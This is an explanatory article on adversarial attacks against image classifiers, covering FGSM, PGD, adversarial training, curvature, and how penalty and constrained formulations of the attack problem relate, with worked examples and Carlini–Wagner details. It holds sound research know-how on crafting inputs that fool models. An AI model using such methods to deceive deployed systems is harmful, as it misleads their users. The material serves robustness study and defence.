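# Penalty formulations of adversarial attacks and efficient solution of the inner maximisation

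## Adversarial examples and the maximisation problem behind them

An adversarial example is an input deliberately and slightly altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The standard case is a photograph with a faint pattern added to its pixels. A person sees no difference, but an image classifier labels a school bus or a dog as an ostrich. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and produced one for every sample on every network they studied. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows that the problem persists, with an altered picture of a panda that current chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all describe as a dog.

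Finding the alteration is an optimisation problem. The best-known defence, adversarial training, solves it repeatedly while the model learns, so the amount of computation each solution takes matters a good deal.

### What the attacker works with

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of numbers, and assigns it one of a fixed set of labels. For an image the numbers are pixel intensities, here on a scale from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes that serves as the usual test bed, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers per image. From these the network computes one score per class. The scores are the logits, z₁ to z_K, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

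p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. A loss function L(x, y) measures how badly the predicted probabilities fit the correct label y. The common choice is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network assigns to y. This loss is close to 0 when p_y is close to 1 and grows without limit as p_y falls towards 0.

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise it. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing derivatives through a network, can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to either the weights or the input. The attacker uses the input gradient, g, which has one entry per pixel. If g₅ = 2, brightening pixel 5 by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. Computing g requires access to the model's weights.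 Carlini and Wagner (2016) argue in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that assuming this access is realistic, because an attacker without it can train a substitute model and transfer the attack to the original.

The perturbation, δ, is the change added to the input. To define "slightly" precisely, we need a way to measure the size of δ. For example, the perturbation of a three-pixel image could be δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0).

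- The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes: 0.03 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.07.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length: √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change: 0.04.

The choice of norm affects how much the pixels can change together. The perturbation (0.04, 0.04, 0.04) has the same ℓ∞ norm as the first perturbation, but its ℓ1 norm is 0.12. An ℓ∞ limit lets every pixel change by the full amount at once, while ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits restrict the combined change across all pixels. The usual ℓ∞ limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in a standard image file. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of these norms matches human perception perfectly.

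### Three ways to state the problem

An attacker wants a high loss and a small perturbation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) formulates this as one problem with two competing objectives. Getting a single answer requires trading them off, and researchers do this in three ways.

| Form | Problem to solve over δ | Chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | the budget ε |
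| Minimum norm | minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the model misclassifying x + δ | what counts as an error |
| Penalty | maximise L(x + δ, y) − λ‖δ‖ | the penalty weight λ |

In each form, x + δ must also remain a valid image, with every pixel between 0 and 1. The names of the forms vary. For example, *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) calls the fixed-budget problem the "max-loss form" and the minimum-norm problem the "min-radius form".

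The fixed-budget problem underlies robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. A minimum-norm attack measures how far each input lies from the nearest misclassified point. The penalty form removes the constraint on perturbation size, which makes it convenient for standard solvers, but one cannot tell from λ how large the resulting perturbation will be.

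Adversarial attacks have used penalties from the start. Szegedy and colleagues wanted the smallest perturbation that would produce a chosen wrong label. They found the constrained problem too hard, so they minimised c‖δ‖ plus the loss for that label, searching over values of c until the attack only just succeeded. (Their c corresponds to λ, and they lowered the loss for a wrong label instead of raising it for the right one.) They noted that this method is exact for convex losses but only approximate for neural networks.

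### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The solver that Szegedy and colleagues used was too slow to run inside a training loop. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, got around this by pretending that the loss is linear near x:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

Under an ℓ∞ budget each δᵢ may lie anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever the other pixels do, so the sum splits into d separate problems. Each term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ goes to the limit in the direction of gᵢ's sign. The exact answer for the linear loss is therefore

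δ = ε · sign(g)

and the loss rises by ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|), that is, by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). With three pixels, g = (2, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, it gives δ = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and a predicted gain of 0.35. An ℓ2 budget of the same size would give a step along g itself, about (0.087, −0.044, 0.022), for a gain of 0.23.

The formula also shows why small changes can do so much damage. If the entries of the gradient have average magnitude m, the gain is εmd, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. For a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 8/255, the gain is roughly 96m.

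FGSM finds the true worst case for logistic regression, which passes a linear score through an increasing function. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% on FGSM images with ε = 0.25. They found that deep networks were vulnerable to the same step and took this as evidence that networks are "too linear" to resist it. That explanation has not held up so well since *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported that an FGSM example usually lies in a different linear piece of the network from the original image, and that the network bends more along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The linear model is therefore useful for making attacks, but it describes the loss poorly over the whole step.

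### Many steps: projected gradient descent

If the gradient changes along the way, the obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this, in the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard:

1. Start from a random δ inside the budget.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + δ.
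3. Add α · sign(g) to δ, where α is a step size smaller than ε.
4. If δ now exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest point that does not.
5. Clip any pixel of x + δ that has left the range from 0 to 1, and go back to step 2.

Step 4 is the projection. The perturbations within a budget form a "ball" around zero, and projecting a perturbation means moving it to the closest point of that ball in Euclidean distance. For an ℓ∞ budget the ball is a box, and projection clips each coordinate separately. With ε = 0.1, for example, the point (0.13, −0.04, −0.11) becomes (0.1, −0.04, −0.1). For an ℓ2 budget, projection shrinks any vector longer than ε to length ε and keeps its direction. Both operations take very little computation. Projecting onto balls with less convenient shapes takes more, which is one motive for using penalties.

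The name is a little off. Cevher (2024), in *Mathematics of Data*, points out that the method climbs, so it is a form of ascent, and that most practitioners take repeated sign steps where the textbook method would follow the gradient itself. (It is descent on the negative of the loss.)

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the fixed-budget problem inside the training of the model. With θ for the weights, and an average over the training examples (x, y), it reads:

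minimise over θ the average of [ maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The bracketed term is the inner maximisation. The trainer takes a batch of images, runs an attack on each, and then updates the weights on the attacked images. It is not obvious that this lowers the outer objective, since the best attack changes whenever the weights do. Mądry and colleagues justify it with Danskin's theorem. Under this theorem, if the inner maximum has a single maximiser δ*, the gradient of the maximum with respect to θ is the gradient of L with δ held at δ*. The theorem requires a continuously differentiable loss and an exact maximiser, and neither is usually available with neural networks. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the observation that the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

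The quality of the inner attack decides what the model learns. Their figures for a wide network on CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, give accuracy in percent:

| Trained on | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| FGSM images | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD images (7 steps) | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

In the middle row, a network trained on FGSM images classifies them more accurately than clean ones, but PGD defeats it every time. The network had learned to recognise the images produced by FGSM's particular approximation to the inner maximisation. Any replacement for the maximisation that uses less computation carries this risk, and an evaluation with the same attack would not reveal it.

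An ordinary weight update needs one forward pass through the network, to compute the loss, and one backward pass, to compute the gradient. Each attack step needs another such pair, so Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Second Order Optimization for Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability*, count N forward-backward passes for N-step PGD. Training with seven steps therefore takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training, while training with FGSM takes twice as much. Testing also takes a lot of computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that a single adversarial example takes dozens of passes, and it evaluates on a quarter of the test images to save computation.

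Robustness has improved slowly since 2017. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the public leaderboard RobustBench correctly classifies 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% under a standard set of four attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The 98 models listed for that budget average 53.44% accuracy under attack.

### Curvature

FGSM ignores the way the gradient changes as the input moves. The Hessian, H, records it: entry (i, j) is the second derivative of the loss with respect to pixels i and j. Adding it to the linear approximation gives the quadratic model

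L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

The curvature of the loss along a unit vector v is vᵀHv. The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular, and the curvature along each one equals its eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue is the largest curvature in any direction. If it is 50, a step of length 0.1 along its eigenvector adds ½ × 50 × 0.01 = 0.25 to the loss beyond what the gradient predicts. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue −50, a step of the same length would leave the loss 0.25 lower than the gradient predicts.

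For a CIFAR-10 image, the Hessian H of the loss with respect to the input has 3,072 eigenvalues and more than nine million entries. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) estimated the eigenvalues at 100 test images and found that only a few were large. A short round of extra training on adversarial examples shrank the eigenvalues sharply. This made the loss closer to linear, so a one-step attack became almost as effective as a 20-step one. At a budget of 4/255, the original network had 38.0% accuracy under one-step FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After the extra training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%.

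Where curvature comes from depends on the network's activation function, the simple nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. The most common is ReLU, max(0, z), which is two straight lines with a kink at zero. A network of ReLUs is piecewise linear: it cuts the input space into regions, and within each the logits are exactly linear in x. The Hessian of the logits is then zero, and all the curvature of the loss at a point comes from the softmax and the cross-entropy. Writing J for the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels,

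H = Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J

This matrix has no negative eigenvalues and, with ten classes, at most nine nonzero ones. It contains no information about the kinks, where the gradient jumps.

Smooth activations spread out the kink in ReLU. Softplus, (1/α) log(1 + exp(αz)), approaches ReLU as α grows, and its second derivative peaks at α/4; for Swish, z/(1 + exp(−αz)), the peak is α/2. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows that these second derivatives enter H directly in a two-layer network. Activations with more curvature were associated with a larger top eigenvalue. But more smoothing is not always better. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied the peak from 1 to 50 and got the most robust models between 4 and 10, although they ran only one training run per setting.

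### Why the maximum is hard to find

Gradient ascent is sure to reach the maximum of a concave function, one that curves downward or not at all in every direction, because such a function has no lower local maxima where the ascent could stop. The loss of a neural network is not concave in its input. For ReLU networks with cross-entropy, the formula above makes the loss convex within each linear region. A convex function on a box takes its maximum at a corner, and the ℓ∞ box around a CIFAR-10 image has 2³⁰⁷² corners. Between regions the slope can jump up or down, which creates further local maxima. Solving the problem exactly is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely to exist. Some models also give misleading gradients, a defect called gradient masking.

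An experimental finding, however, made the field more optimistic. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The runs ended at many different places, about as far apart as random points in the box, but the loss there was nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The result is good evidence about what gradient methods find but weaker evidence about the worst case, because all the runs used the same method, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that there might be isolated maxima with much higher loss that PGD does not reach.

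## When a penalty gives the same answer as a constraint

Whether the fixed-budget problem and the penalty problem have the same solutions depends on the shape of the loss and the kind of penalty. Papers on attacks often treat the two as the same task. For example, *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives the version with a budget ε, then offers the version with a weight λ as an alternative.

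### Four replacements for a constraint

Write s for the size ‖δ‖ of the perturbation and L(δ) for the loss at x + δ. To get rid of the constraint s ≤ ε, an attacker can add one of four terms to the loss:

- The Lagrangian term, −λ(s − ε), puts a price of λ on every unit of size, whether or not the perturbation is within the budget. Since λε is a constant, it has the same maximisers as the penalty form L(δ) − λ‖δ‖.
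- The quadratic penalty, −λ·max(0, s − ε)², costs nothing within the budget and grows with the square of the excess.
- The hinge penalty, −λ·max(0, s − ε), also costs nothing within the budget but grows in proportion to the excess.
- The logarithmic barrier, t·log(ε − s), drops to minus infinity as s approaches ε, so the perturbation stays strictly inside the budget. Its weight t is a small positive number.

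A simple example shows how a penalty and a constraint differ. If δ is a single number, the maximum of δ subject to δ ≤ 1 is 1.

| Device | Function to maximise | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian term | δ − λ(δ − 1) | every δ if λ = 1, otherwise none |
| Quadratic penalty | δ − λ·max(0, δ − 1)² | 1 + 1/(2λ) |
| Hinge penalty | δ − λ·max(0, δ − 1) | 1 if λ > 1; every δ ≥ 1 if λ = 1; none if λ < 1 |
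| Logarithmic barrier | δ + t·log(1 − δ) | 1 − t |

With the Lagrangian term, the function is a straight line of slope 1 − λ, so it has no peak. With the quadratic penalty, the slope beyond the limit is 1 − 2λ(δ − 1), which reaches zero at δ = 1 + 1/(2λ). The peak is therefore at 1.05 for λ = 10 and 1.005 for λ = 100, and no finite weight puts it at 1. The hinge changes the slope from 1 to 1 − λ at the limit, so the peak is exactly there when λ exceeds 1. (At λ = 1, δ = 1 is still a maximiser, but every larger δ ties with it.) A penalty that gives the constrained answer at a finite weight is called an exact penalty. The barrier puts the maximiser inside the limit, at 0.95 for t = 0.05.

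An entry of "none" in the table means that the function increases without bound in some direction. Nocedal and Wright warn in the textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* that this can happen even when the constrained problem has a unique solution. In an image attack, the pixel range prevents this, so a weight that is too small instead sends the perturbation to the edge of that range.

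The hinge needs its kink to give the same answer as the constraint. A smooth penalty that is zero everywhere within the budget must also have zero slope at the budget's edge, so the penalised objective has the same slope there as the loss. The loss is usually still rising at that point, which is why the constraint matters. The maximiser therefore lies slightly outside the budget, whatever the weight.

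An attacker who uses a barrier and stops early still has an allowed perturbation, whereas one who uses a quadratic penalty has to shrink the result to fit. Barriers need a starting point strictly inside the constraint, and δ = 0 always qualifies. MIT's *NLP Slides 2005* (2005) prove that the barrier solutions approach the constrained solution as t goes to zero, if the solver finds the global optimum each time. According to *Interior Methods for Nonlinear Optimization* (Forsgren, Gill and Wright, 2002), barrier methods were popular in the 1960s, fell out of favour because of a vague anxiety about them, and are now widely used.

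### From a penalty to a budget

Suppose that δ* is a global maximiser of L(δ) − λs(δ) for some λ ≥ 0, and take any other perturbation δ that is no larger. By assumption

L(δ) − λs(δ) ≤ L(δ*) − λs(δ*),

which rearranges to

L(δ) ≤ L(δ*) − λ(s(δ*) − s(δ)).

The bracket is not negative because δ is no larger than δ*, so L(δ) ≤ L(δ*). No perturbation of size s(δ*) or smaller has a higher loss than δ*, so δ* solves the fixed-budget problem for the budget ε = s(δ*).

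The argument needs only a nonnegative λ and a global maximiser. The loss may be discontinuous, and the perturbations may come from any set. Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, pointed this out and called the method "fail-safe", meaning that it may not find a solution, but any solution it finds is a true one.

The argument assumes a global maximiser, which is a strong requirement for neural networks, but weaker versions hold without one. If δ* is only a local maximiser, the same inequalities hold for nearby perturbations, so δ* is a local solution of the constrained problem at its own size. If an attack gets within 0.1 of the penalised maximum, its loss is within 0.1 of the best possible for its size, though the attacker still can't choose that size.

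### From a budget to a penalty weight

Usually we fix ε first and then look for a λ that leads to it. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, remark that for many practical problems no such λ exists.

To see when there is one, let V(ε) be the highest loss within budget ε, that is, the true worst case as a function of the budget. Bertsekas (1976), in *Multiplier Methods*, calls its counterpart for minimisation the perturbation function. A weight λ leads to budget ε if

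V(r) ≤ V(ε) + λ(r − ε) for every budget r.

In a graph of V, the right-hand side is a straight line with slope λ through the point at ε, and the whole graph must lie on or below this line. If V is concave, the tangent at ε meets this condition. No line meets it if the point at ε lies below a straight segment joining two other points on the graph.

Three assumptions make V concave:

1. The loss is concave in δ.
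2. The size is convex in δ, as every norm is.
3. The allowed perturbations form a convex set, as they do when each pixel has a lower and an upper limit.

The midpoint of the best perturbations for budgets 1 and 3 has size at most 2. Because the loss is concave, the loss at the midpoint is at least the average of the losses at those two perturbations, so V(2) is at least the average of V(1) and V(3).

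The tangent must also have a finite slope. It does if some perturbation lies strictly inside the budget, which is known as Slater's condition, and δ = 0 meets this condition for every positive ε. With a budget of zero, the slope can be infinite. One example, which the MIT slides state as a minimisation, is to maximise δ subject to δ² ≤ 0. The only allowed value is δ = 0, but V(r) = √r has infinite slope at r = 0, so no finite λ keeps δ at 0.

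The remaining condition is that the loss is concave, which neural networks violate. This condition is sufficient but not always necessary. Boyd and Vandenberghe's Stanford slides *Duality* show that optimising any quadratic function over an ℓ2 ball has a valid multiplier, even when the function is not concave. This result covers a quadratic model of the loss under an ℓ2 budget, even if the model curves upward in some directions. It no longer applies once pixel limits are added.

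### The multiplier and the optimality conditions

The slope of V at ε is the multiplier, written λ* to distinguish it from a chosen penalty weight. If λ* = 3.5, loosening the budget by 0.01 raises the worst-case loss by about 0.035. For the linear loss that FGSM assumes, λ* is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, which is 3.5 in the earlier three-pixel example. Under an ℓ2 budget, it would be the gradient's ℓ2 norm, about 2.29.

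A solution δ and its multiplier normally satisfy four conditions, which optimisation texts call the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT conditions. Leaving out the pixel limits, which would bring multipliers of their own, they are:

1. s(δ) ≤ ε.
2. λ* ≥ 0.
3. λ*(s(δ) − ε) = 0, so the price is positive only if the perturbation uses up the whole budget.
4. The gradient of the loss at x + δ equals λ* times the gradient of s at δ.

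Under an ℓ2 budget, the gradient of s is the unit vector along δ. At a solution that uses up the budget, the gradient of the loss therefore points in the same direction as δ. Its length is the multiplier, so an attacker can compute the multiplier from a finished attack.

For a concave loss, these conditions guarantee a global solution. Without concavity the guarantee is lost, and even the correct multiplier can fail as a penalty weight. Take the loss ½δ² for δ between 0 and 2, with a budget of 1. The solution is δ = 1 and the multiplier is 1. The penalised objective ½δ² − δ has its minimum of −0.5 at δ = 1 and its maximum of 0 at both ends of the range, so gradient ascent that starts near δ = 1 moves away from it. Bertsekas lists this as a serious disadvantage of methods that use the Lagrangian alone, which work only if the problem has the right curvature near the solution. ReLU networks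 often lack this curvature because their cross-entropy loss is piecewise convex.

### A size that no price selects

The failure is easiest to see with only a few possible sizes. Suppose that a perturbation can have size 0, 1, 2 or 3, and that the best losses at these sizes are 0, 1.5, 1.7 and 3. Subtracting λ per unit of size gives:

| λ | Size 0 | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
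| 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 1 or 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | −1.3 | −1.5 | 0 or 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −2.3 | −3 | 0 |

The penalty selects size 3 when λ is below 0.75, size 1 from there up to 1.5, and size 0 after that. It never selects size 2, because size 2 would need λ below 0.2 to beat size 1 and above 1.3 to beat size 3. An attacker with a budget of 2 who searches over λ will see the selected size jump from 3 to 1 at 0.75. Settling for size 1 gives a loss of 1.5, when size 2 would have given 1.7.

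In a graph of loss against size, the point for size 2 lies below the straight line from size 1 to size 3. *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution to an Integer Programming Problem* (1968) shows that the same thing happens in allocation problems with yes-or-no choices, where multipliers can produce a solution only if it is a corner of the surrounding convex set. Kanzow and Weiß (2025), in *A Modified Exact Penalty Approach for General Constrained ℓ0-Sparse Optimization Problems*, describe the same asymmetry for sparse problems, where size is the number of nonzero entries. Any solution to the problem with a fixed penalty on each nonzero entry also solves the constrained problem whose limit is that solution's number of nonzero entries, but the converse is not always true. Their numerical tests include adversarial attacks.

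The Lagrangian still gives an upper bound on V(ε). For any λ ≥ 0, the maximum of L(δ) − λ(s(δ) − ε) over all perturbations is at least V(ε), because the extra term is never negative for perturbations within the budget. This is weak duality, and it doesn't require concavity. The lowest bound over all λ ≥ 0 is the dual bound. At budget 2, it occurs at λ = 0.75, where the maximum penalised loss is 0.75 and adding 2λ = 1.5 gives 2.25. The true value is 1.7, so the duality gap is 0.55. An attacker who used sizes 1 and 3 half the time each would average a loss of 2.25. The bound is only valid if the solver finds the global maximum of the penalised problem. A gradient attack that stops at a local maximum may give a value below the true worst case.

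The gap also depends on how one writes the constraint, as Boyd and Vandenberghe note for duality in general. The constraints s ≤ 2 and s² ≤ 4 are equivalent, but penalising s² instead of s lowers the dual bound from 2.25 to about 2.06. Even then, no λ makes size 2 the maximiser of the penalised objective. Penalising s⁵ does, for λ around 0.0063, because it greatly lowers the objective at size 3 but hardly changes it at sizes 1 and 2.

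A hinge does this more directly. With a penalty of λ·max(0, s − 2), sizes 0, 1 and 2 keep their losses of 0, 1.5 and 1.7, and size 3 drops to 3 − λ. Size 2 ties for first place at λ = 1.3 and wins outright above that. (A quadratic penalty would succeed here too, but only because there are no sizes between 2 and 3 for it to overshoot to.)

### Why the hinge does not need concavity

The hinge works for a much wider class of losses than the Lagrangian term. Kanzow and Weiß restate a theorem of the mathematician Frank Clarke that covers it. Suppose that the loss can change by at most K per unit of distance, in the same norm that measures the perturbation. K is a Lipschitz constant of the loss. Take any perturbation δ that exceeds the budget and shrink it towards zero until its size is ε, which moves it a distance of s(δ) − ε. Call the result δ′. Every pixel stays within its limits, since the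 original image and x + δ were both valid. Then

L(δ) − λ(s(δ) − ε) ≤ L(δ′) + (K − λ)(s(δ) − ε).

If λ is at least K, the last term is zero or negative, so a perturbation that exceeds the budget achieves no higher penalised objective than δ′. Every solution of the fixed-budget problem then also maximises the penalised objective. If λ is greater than K, the penalised objective has no other global maximisers.

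K is a safe weight but often larger than necessary. In the four-size example, the steepest rise is 1.5, between sizes 0 and 1, but a weight of 1.3 is enough because only the gains beyond the budget matter. When V is concave, the threshold is the multiplier. Nocedal and Wright show that, with several constraints, a well-behaved local solution is also a local solution of the hinge problem once the weight exceeds the largest multiplier. The theory is more delicate when the constraint set is unbounded. *Exact Penalty Functions in Optimization with Unbounded Constraint Sets* (Jiao, Pham and Tuyen, 2025) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for that case. Image attacks avoid this difficulty because pixels have a finite range.

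Exactness means only that the penalised and constrained problems have the same maximisers. For a neural network, the hinge problem still has as many local maxima as the original, and an attacker rarely knows K.

### One weight, different sizes

Even when every image has a valid multiplier, the multiplier varies between images. Suppose the best loss at size s is a·s − s²/2, where a is the initial slope. The penalised loss a·s − s²/2 − λs is highest at s = a − λ, or at s = 0 if a − λ is negative.

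| Image | Size at λ = 1 | λ that gives size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| a = 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| a = 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |

With the same λ for all three images, the first gets a perturbation five times as large as the second's, and the third gets none. The share of images the model still classifies correctly under this attack is therefore not its robust accuracy at any single budget.

The differences between real images can be far larger. In a two-class logistic model with weight vector w, the length of the loss gradient is (1 − p_y)‖w‖, where p_y is the probability of the correct class. An image with p_y = 0.5 has a gradient 500 times as long as one with p_y = 0.999. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which the best penalty weight for an attack varied by orders of magnitude across images and models. Those weights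 are mostly for minimum-norm attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's, which penalise failure to fool the model, but they vary for the same reason. Such attacks typically search for a weight for each image and run the optimiser again for every value they try.

### Why not simply use a very large weight?

A large enough weight would make the quadratic penalty accurate on every image. At the maximiser, the slope of the penalty, 2λ times the excess, equals the slope of V, so the excess is about λ*/(2λ). In the one-variable example it is 1/(2λ). The excess is larger for images with a steeper loss, and halving it requires doubling the weight.

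Bertsekas works through a problem with two variables that must sum to 1. He doubles the penalty weight after each minimisation, and the quadratic penalty takes 16 minimisations to come close to the solution. An augmented Lagrangian method, which also keeps an estimate of the multiplier, takes 7.

Each of these problems is also harder to solve than the one before. To see why, maximise δ₁ + δ₂ − ½δ₂² subject to δ₁ ≤ 1, which has its solution at (1, 1). Beyond the limit, the quadratic penalty makes the objective curve downward by 2λ along δ₁, while the curvature along δ₂ stays at 1. The ratio between the largest and smallest curvature is the condition number, and a problem in which it is large is ill-conditioned. Gradient ascent has to keep its steps short enough for the sharpest curve, and a safe choice is 1/(2λ). With such short steps it crawls along δ₂:

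| λ | Overshoot in δ₁ | Condition number | Steps to cut the error in δ₂ a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 20 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 2,000 | about 9,200 |

By comparison, PGD in adversarial training usually has to make do with seven to ten steps.

The same happens in higher dimensions. Nocedal and Wright show that near the solution of a quadratic-penalty problem, the second-derivative matrix has about one eigenvalue per constraint that grows with the penalty weight, while the rest stay roughly constant. An attack with one budget on a CIFAR-10 image would have one growing eigenvalue and 3,071 roughly constant ones. Nocedal and Wright expect iterative solvers, including conjugate gradient, to perform poorly on such problems without a correction for the bad scaling.

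Newton's method, which solves a linear system with the full second-derivative matrix at each step, is less sensitive to scaling. Stanford's *Augmented Lagrangian Methods* (2019) shows how to rewrite that system without large numbers, but adds that this "doesn't save the quadratic penalty method". While the perturbation is still far from the edge of the budget, the computed steps lead away from the constraint instead of towards it, and progress is likely to be too slow.

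Barriers have a similar problem. In the one-variable example, a barrier with t = 0.05 misses the limit by 0.05 and has a curvature of 1/t = 20 at its maximiser, the same error and curvature as the quadratic penalty at λ = 10. A hinge can keep a moderate weight, but its kink can make gradient ascent oscillate. At λ = 10, a step size of 0.01 moves δ up by 0.01 inside the limit and back by 0.09 outside it, so δ keeps oscillating between roughly 0.91 and 1.01 unless the step size shrinks. Raising the weight makes the oscillations larger.

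## Penalising failure to fool the model

A minimum-norm attack must make the model wrong, and this constraint is hard to handle with gradients. The predicted label is constant until it jumps to another class, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and does not indicate whether the attack is getting closer. The attacks below, published between 2013 and 2019, replace the constraint with a penalty that applies while the model is still right. Evaluators have since moved on to faster methods, but these attacks established the penalty approach.

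### The first version

The attack by Szegedy and colleagues minimises

λ‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, target label)

where the target is the wrong label that the attacker wants. The solver was L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of a function from its most recent gradients, in a variant that accepts limits on each variable. If λ is too large, leaving the image alone scores best. If it is too small, the attack changes the image more than it needs to. The best λ is the largest at which the label still changes. (The paper asks for the smallest weight, which would be right if the weight multiplied the loss.)

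On MNIST, adversarial perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square) made one network with two hidden layers misclassify every training image. Random noise about five times as large (0.3 per pixel) made it misclassify only 5% of images.

### The margin loss

Carlini and Wagner kept this structure but put the weight on the loss. Their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

where f is zero or less exactly when the model outputs the target label. A larger c now puts more emphasis on success. They tried seven versions of f on MNIST, and these are the results for five of them with randomly chosen target labels:

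| Loss f | Attacks that succeeded | Mean ℓ2 distance when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 |
| Margin between probabilities | 44% | 3.22 |
| 0.5 minus the target's probability | 55% | 4.03 |
| Margin between logits | 100% | 3.47 |
| Smoothed margin between logits | 100% | 3.53 |

(The 3.22 is low because the attack succeeded on fewer than half of the images, probably the easier ones.) They chose the margin between logits:

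f = max(0, z_other − z_target)

Here z_other is the highest logit among the classes other than the target. Suppose the logits are 7 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for ship, and the target is dog. Then f is 3. It falls to zero when the dog logit equals the cat logit, and stays at zero if the dog logit rises further. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes that once the model outputs the target label, only the distance is left to minimise, so the attack moves the image back towards the original. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so it keeps rewarding extra confidence in the target label.

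Carlini and Wagner explain the differences between the losses by their slopes. Suppose the target's probability is one in a million. Raising its logit slightly then raises the probability by only about a millionth as much, so a loss based on the probability is almost flat at the original image. The attack therefore needs a very large c to start changing the image. For the loss "0.5 minus the target's probability", the average c was about a million. By the time the probability reaches 0.5, the slope is 250,000 times larger, and the same c makes the loss far outweigh the distance term. Logits, by contrast, change almost linearly between an image and its adversarial example, so a single c can suit the whole path.

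This explanation is convincing for the losses based on probabilities but less so for cross-entropy, where the logarithm cancels the tiny factor. The smoothed logit margin, which equals cross-entropy up to a constant when there are two classes, did almost as well as the plain margin. The problem is clearer in untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong label and raise the cross-entropy of the correct one. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) note in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that the correct label's probability often starts very close to 1, so this loss starts near zero and grows by several orders of magnitude during the attack.

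### Keeping pixels in range

Carlini and Wagner also removed the limits on the pixels by a change of variables. For each pixel, they optimised a number w that can take any value, and set

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

The hyperbolic tangent lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel always lies between 0 and 1. For example, w = 0 gives 0.5, w = 1.1 gives 0.9 and w = 3 gives 0.9975.

They compared the change of variables with two kinds of clipping. Clipping the pixels after each step can disrupt optimisers with momentum, which carry over part of the previous step. Clipping inside the loss function gives a pixel that has overshot its limit a gradient of zero, so it may never return to the allowed range. With the logit margin, the mean distances were 3.47 for the change of variables, 3.41 for clipping after each step and 4.11 for clipping inside the loss. The change of variables was therefore useful mainly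 because it let them use Adam, which adapts the step size for each variable but has no built-in support for limits. Adam found solutions as good as those of plain gradient descent in far fewer steps.

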